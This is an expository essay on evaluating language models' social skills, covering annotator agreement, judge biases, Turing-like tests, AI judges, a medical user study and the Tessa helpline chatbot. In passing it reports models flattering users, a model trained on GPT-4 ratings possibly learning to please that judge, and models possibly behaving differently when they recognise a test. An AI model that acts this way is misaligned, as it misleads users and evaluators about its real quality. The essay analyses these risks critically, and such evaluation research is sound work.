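All three annotators chose the same label in 39% of the comparisons, only two agreed in 53%, and all three differed in 8%. Wang and colleagues call this a high level of consistency, because annotators who picked labels at random would all agree only 6% of the time.

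A standard statistic gives a less flattering picture. It starts from how often two annotators agree. Any two agree in all the unanimous cases, and one pair out of three agrees when the vote is two to one. That makes 0.39 + 0.53/3, or about 57%. The statistic, kappa, then corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If annotators used all four labels equally often, pₑ would be 25% and κ would be 0.42. But they chose B in 44% of votes, A in 39%, and one of the other two labels in 17%. Two people guessing with those frequencies would agree about 36% of the time, which lowers κ to roughly 0.3.

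Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Alpha should be almost the same as κ in a design like this one, and Social Arena's annotators fall far short of that standard. The comparison is a little harsh, since κ counts "A is better" against "both are good" as a complete disagreement. Still, the three annotators' votes seem to reflect their personal opinions more than a fact they were all judging.

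Wang and colleagues at least publish enough for readers to do the calculation. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may be lower across the field.

### More judges or more conversations

Ratings can still be useful when individual judges agree poorly, because averaging across judges removes much of the noise. Suppose many models each have one conversation with a person, and judges rate each model's tact. Lasting differences between models contribute a variance of 20 to the ratings, differences between conversations with the same model contribute 30, and disagreement between judges contributes 50.

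Judges who read the same conversation have the first two components in common, so the reliability of one judge's rating of that conversation is (20 + 30) / 100, or 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If one judge's ratings have a reliability (r) of 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average of three judges, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten. At r = 0.50, if the total variance in one judge's ratings is 100, 50 comes from differences between the models and 50 from disagreement between judges. Averaging over ten judges divides the variance from disagreement by ten, which leaves 5, so the reliability is 50 / (50 + 5) = 0.91.

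But 0.91 is the reliability of a judgement about one conversation. For a claim about the model, differences between its conversations also count as error, and having ten judges read the same transcript doesn't reduce that error.

| Ratings collected for each model | Reliability for a conversation | Reliability for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation, 1 judge | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 conversation, 10 judges | 0.91 | 0.36 |
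| 10 conversations, 1 judge each | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 conversations, 10 judges each | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The second and third rows both use ten ratings per model, but the design in the third is about twice as reliable for comparing models. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually pay for more conversations rather than more judges. The conversations should also be with different people, so that the result doesn't depend on a single partner effect.

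Averaging across judges can't remove a preference they all share. If 5 of the 20 points of variance between models came from a shared liking for fluent writing, the reliability in the last row would still be 0.85, but only 64% of the variance in the averages would reflect tact.

### What judges may reward besides tact

Length is the easiest such preference to check. In Social Arena, the longer reply won 51% of comparisons, which is close to chance. This is reassuring about that study but is weak evidence about others, because the instructions limited every reply to between one and three sentences. Annotators chose the second reply slightly more often than the first, but random ordering should cancel this out between models.

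Fluency and flattery are harder to rule out as reasons for a high rating. Someone whom a model has just praised for how she handled a cancelled project has an obvious reason to rate the model highly, though the praise may leave her worse off if she handled it badly. Outside judges don't receive the compliment, so they may notice the flattery, but they may also miss that she badly needed encouragement. Collecting ratings from both would show where they differ. Asking the conversation partner again some weeks later would also help, since by then the pleasure of the compliment will have worn off and any advice the model gave will have had time to work or fail.

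Written rules can limit such preferences, but they also build in a view of good behaviour. Social Arena told its annotators to mark down a compromise that makes a character look weak and causes trouble later, and to be careful about sympathising with somebody who has cheated or stolen. Many people would accept both rules, but a counsellor might well reject the second. Annotators who follow the same rules will agree with each other more often, but the higher reliability then partly reflects agreement with the people who wrote the rules.

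Culture raises the same difficulty. About half of the annotators were native speakers of English and half of Chinese, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the preferences. Pooling the votes can hide disagreement between groups. If 70% of one group prefers a frank reply and 70% of an equally large group prefers a tactful evasion, the total is a tie, although almost nobody thinks the two replies are equally good. Reporting each group's results separately would reveal the disagreement.

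Judges' ratings may also depend on whether they think a reply comes from an AI. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and indicated whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with justifications that they believed came from an AI, whoever had actually written them. The study describes this as a bias, and it looks like prejudice against AI, but it might partly arise because people who disliked an argument concluded that a machine had written it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly labelling justifications as human or AI.

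Whether researchers should tell judges which partner is an AI depends on what the study is meant to show. A comparison between models and people is fairer if judges don't know which is which. But chatbot users generally know they are talking to a chatbot, so ratings from judges who thought they were talking to a person may not hold in actual use. The choice matters less when researchers compare two models, because both would be labelled as AI.

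### Passing for human

The Turing test is the best-known test in which people judge a machine's conversation. The judge has to work out whether the other party is a person. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of this kind, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

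Only one of its six tasks was a conversation. In the others, people and machines wrote captions for pictures, gave word associations, named the main colour of an image, listed objects in it, or looked around it while the researchers tracked or simulated their gaze. These five tasks were not designed to measure social competence and provide little evidence about it.

The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025) reports that judges who read finished conversations recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47%. The average of the two, 57%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges did far better when they could ask the questions themselves. In a live version, each judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every judge correctly identified which was which.

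Taking part in the conversation may not explain the whole difference. Judges in the live version chose the topics, and could ask about family or politics until a reply was a refusal or revealed that it came from an AI. But they also had a person to compare the model with, they faced only one model, and small differences in timing and length may have helped them. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled, judges started to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversations got longer.

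Newer models do better in live tests as well. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a model. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had a prompt describing what sort of person to be, but far less often without that prompt.

The effect of the prompt is a good reason to treat passing for human and social competence as different constructs. A persona can make a model sound like a particular kind of person without making it any better at noticing that someone is upset. Results for BlenderBot, an older chatbot, also support this distinction. Zhang and colleagues found that when two AI systems talked to each other, judges took BlenderBot for a person 67% of the time. In conversations between two real people, judges recognised the participants as human only 64% of the time. BlenderBot passed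 for human slightly more often than ChatGPT-3.5, though few people would choose it to provide emotional support.

Seeming human and being socially competent can even conflict. A chatbot that honestly tells a lonely user it is not a person fails the test immediately. Typing errors, slow replies and ignorance of chemistry all help a model pass, but they don't demonstrate tact. The two constructs do overlap somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues report that the models in the live test struggled to express human values and emotions, which helped judges identify them as AI. But a verdict of "human" doesn't show whether the judge was persuaded by the model's warmth or by its spelling mistakes.

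The argument extends beyond social skills. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a University of Cambridge centre, describes a policy article in *Science* that calls for evaluation to move away from judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace people.

### When an AI judge can replace people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another AI model do the rating. *SOTOPIA* examined to what extent GPT-4 could replace human judges. The researchers set GPT-4's temperature to 0 to keep its ratings stable, but this does not show whether the ratings are correct.

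An AI judge should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on the same material. On 152 comparisons from Social Arena, a human annotator matched the experts' label 84% of the time, while four AI judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) matched it 43% to 45% of the time. If the experts used the four labels in about the same proportions as the annotators did, a judge that always answered "B" would have matched them 44% of the time.

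The human figure needs some caution, because two ordinary annotators agreed only about 57% of the time on the full set. The 152 comparisons may have been unusually clear, or the annotators who judged them unusually good. Neither would explain the AI judges' errors, since they judged the same comparisons. The AI judges may mostly have erred by calling narrow wins ties. If so, they might still rank the models in roughly the right order over thousands of comparisons. Researchers could check this by computing the leaderboard from the AI votes and comparing it with the human one.

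AI judges do better when the task is narrower. The judge models for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* agreed closely, but they only had to check each answer against a list of required points. Whether an answer mentions the open access panels is much closer to a matter of fact than whether Alex should have changed the subject.

Results from the Turing-like tests also depend heavily on the exact task. Zhang and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to tell human captions from machine captions. The classifiers correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. However, the classifiers had seen many labelled examples. When they were given as few as the human judges had, they did worse than the judges on captions. On conversations, they also did slightly worse than human judges when the text came from a model they hadn't been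 trained on. General-purpose chatbots can be much worse at detecting AI. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven of them identified just three AI participants in 98 tests.

Scores can also mislead when the same judge is used for training and testing. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to improve models' social behaviour. A model trained this way may learn to produce what GPT-4 rates highly, which would raise its score when GPT-4 does the grading, whether or not people notice any improvement. *SOTOPIA-π* therefore collected human ratings too.

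An AI judge is probably safe to use once its judgements have matched people's on a sample of the same kind of conversation, in each language or dialect that matters and for each model being compared. Checking each model separately matters because a judge that is right 80% of the time overall could still favour models that write as it does. Evaluators also have to repeat the check when the models change, because agreement on older models' clumsy replies doesn't guarantee agreement on newer models' smoother ones.

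### Whether good answers help real users

The most careful study of people using models for a specific purpose comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

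Given the full scenario and working on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

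| Cases in which a relevant condition appears | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the answer of the model working alone | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| anywhere in the conversation with a user | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| in the user's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The table shows two losses. The first happened because the models often didn't get the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out some of these facts. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The second loss happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

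The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the users. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

This isn't a study of social competence, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The participants were also acting out an illness, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully or argue less with the advice. But part of the failure was social. A good doctor notices what a patient has left out, asks about it, and makes sure the important point doesn't get lost among the others. A multiple-choice question supplies all the facts in advance, so it doesn't test these skills.

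Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without real users would have predicted their results. They compared the models' scores on medical exam questions with users' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam scores were higher in 26 of them and largely unrelated to how users did. Simulated users did better than real people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

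That is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee a good result for users, but weaker evidence that exam scores are useless for choosing between models. With 30 data points, the study could easily miss a true correlation of about 0.3, and because it had only three models, most of the variation came from the scenarios. To find out whether models with higher scores help people more, researchers would need many more models, each with its own group of users.

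There is less evidence on social tests, but it is similar. Lv and colleagues compared nine models and found that those that recognised emotions more accurately didn't get better ratings for dialogue, although the difference in scoring format may partly explain this. For captions, Zhang and colleagues found pairs of models with similar imitation scores but quite different scores on the standard metrics. None of these studies relates a range of scores on a social video benchmark to how the same models perform in conversation with people.

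Riemer and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation of why benchmark scores and human assessments might differ. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another person will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that person. Someone playing rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock may correctly predict the next rock and still fail to play paper. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that a worried patient will probably leave out embarrassing symptoms, but not ask about them. Most static benchmarks test only prediction. To test adaptation, researchers have to let the model act and see whether it changes its behaviour to suit the other person.

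Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently from how they would with ordinary users.

### The case of Tessa

People who doubt test scores have in mind cases like Tessa, the helpline chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew in May 2023. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues recount that it had given advice about weight loss and daily calorie deficits, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders and contradicted the association's purpose.

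The case shows that a chatbot can do harm in the setting its operator intended it for. It doesn't show how often this happens, since people rarely write about the helpline conversations that went well. It also doesn't show that benchmarks failed to predict the harm, because Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' account of Tessa includes no benchmark score. The fault might have been poor social understanding, a lack of medical knowledge or bad instructions. The same advice would have been appropriate for a healthy person who wanted to lose weight.

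More human assessment before the launch might have caught the problem, but only if judges had read enough conversations. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 1,000, judges who read 100 conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰). If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. On a busy helpline, a rate below that could still mean harmful advice to several people a week, so the operator would have to keep reviewing conversations after the launch.
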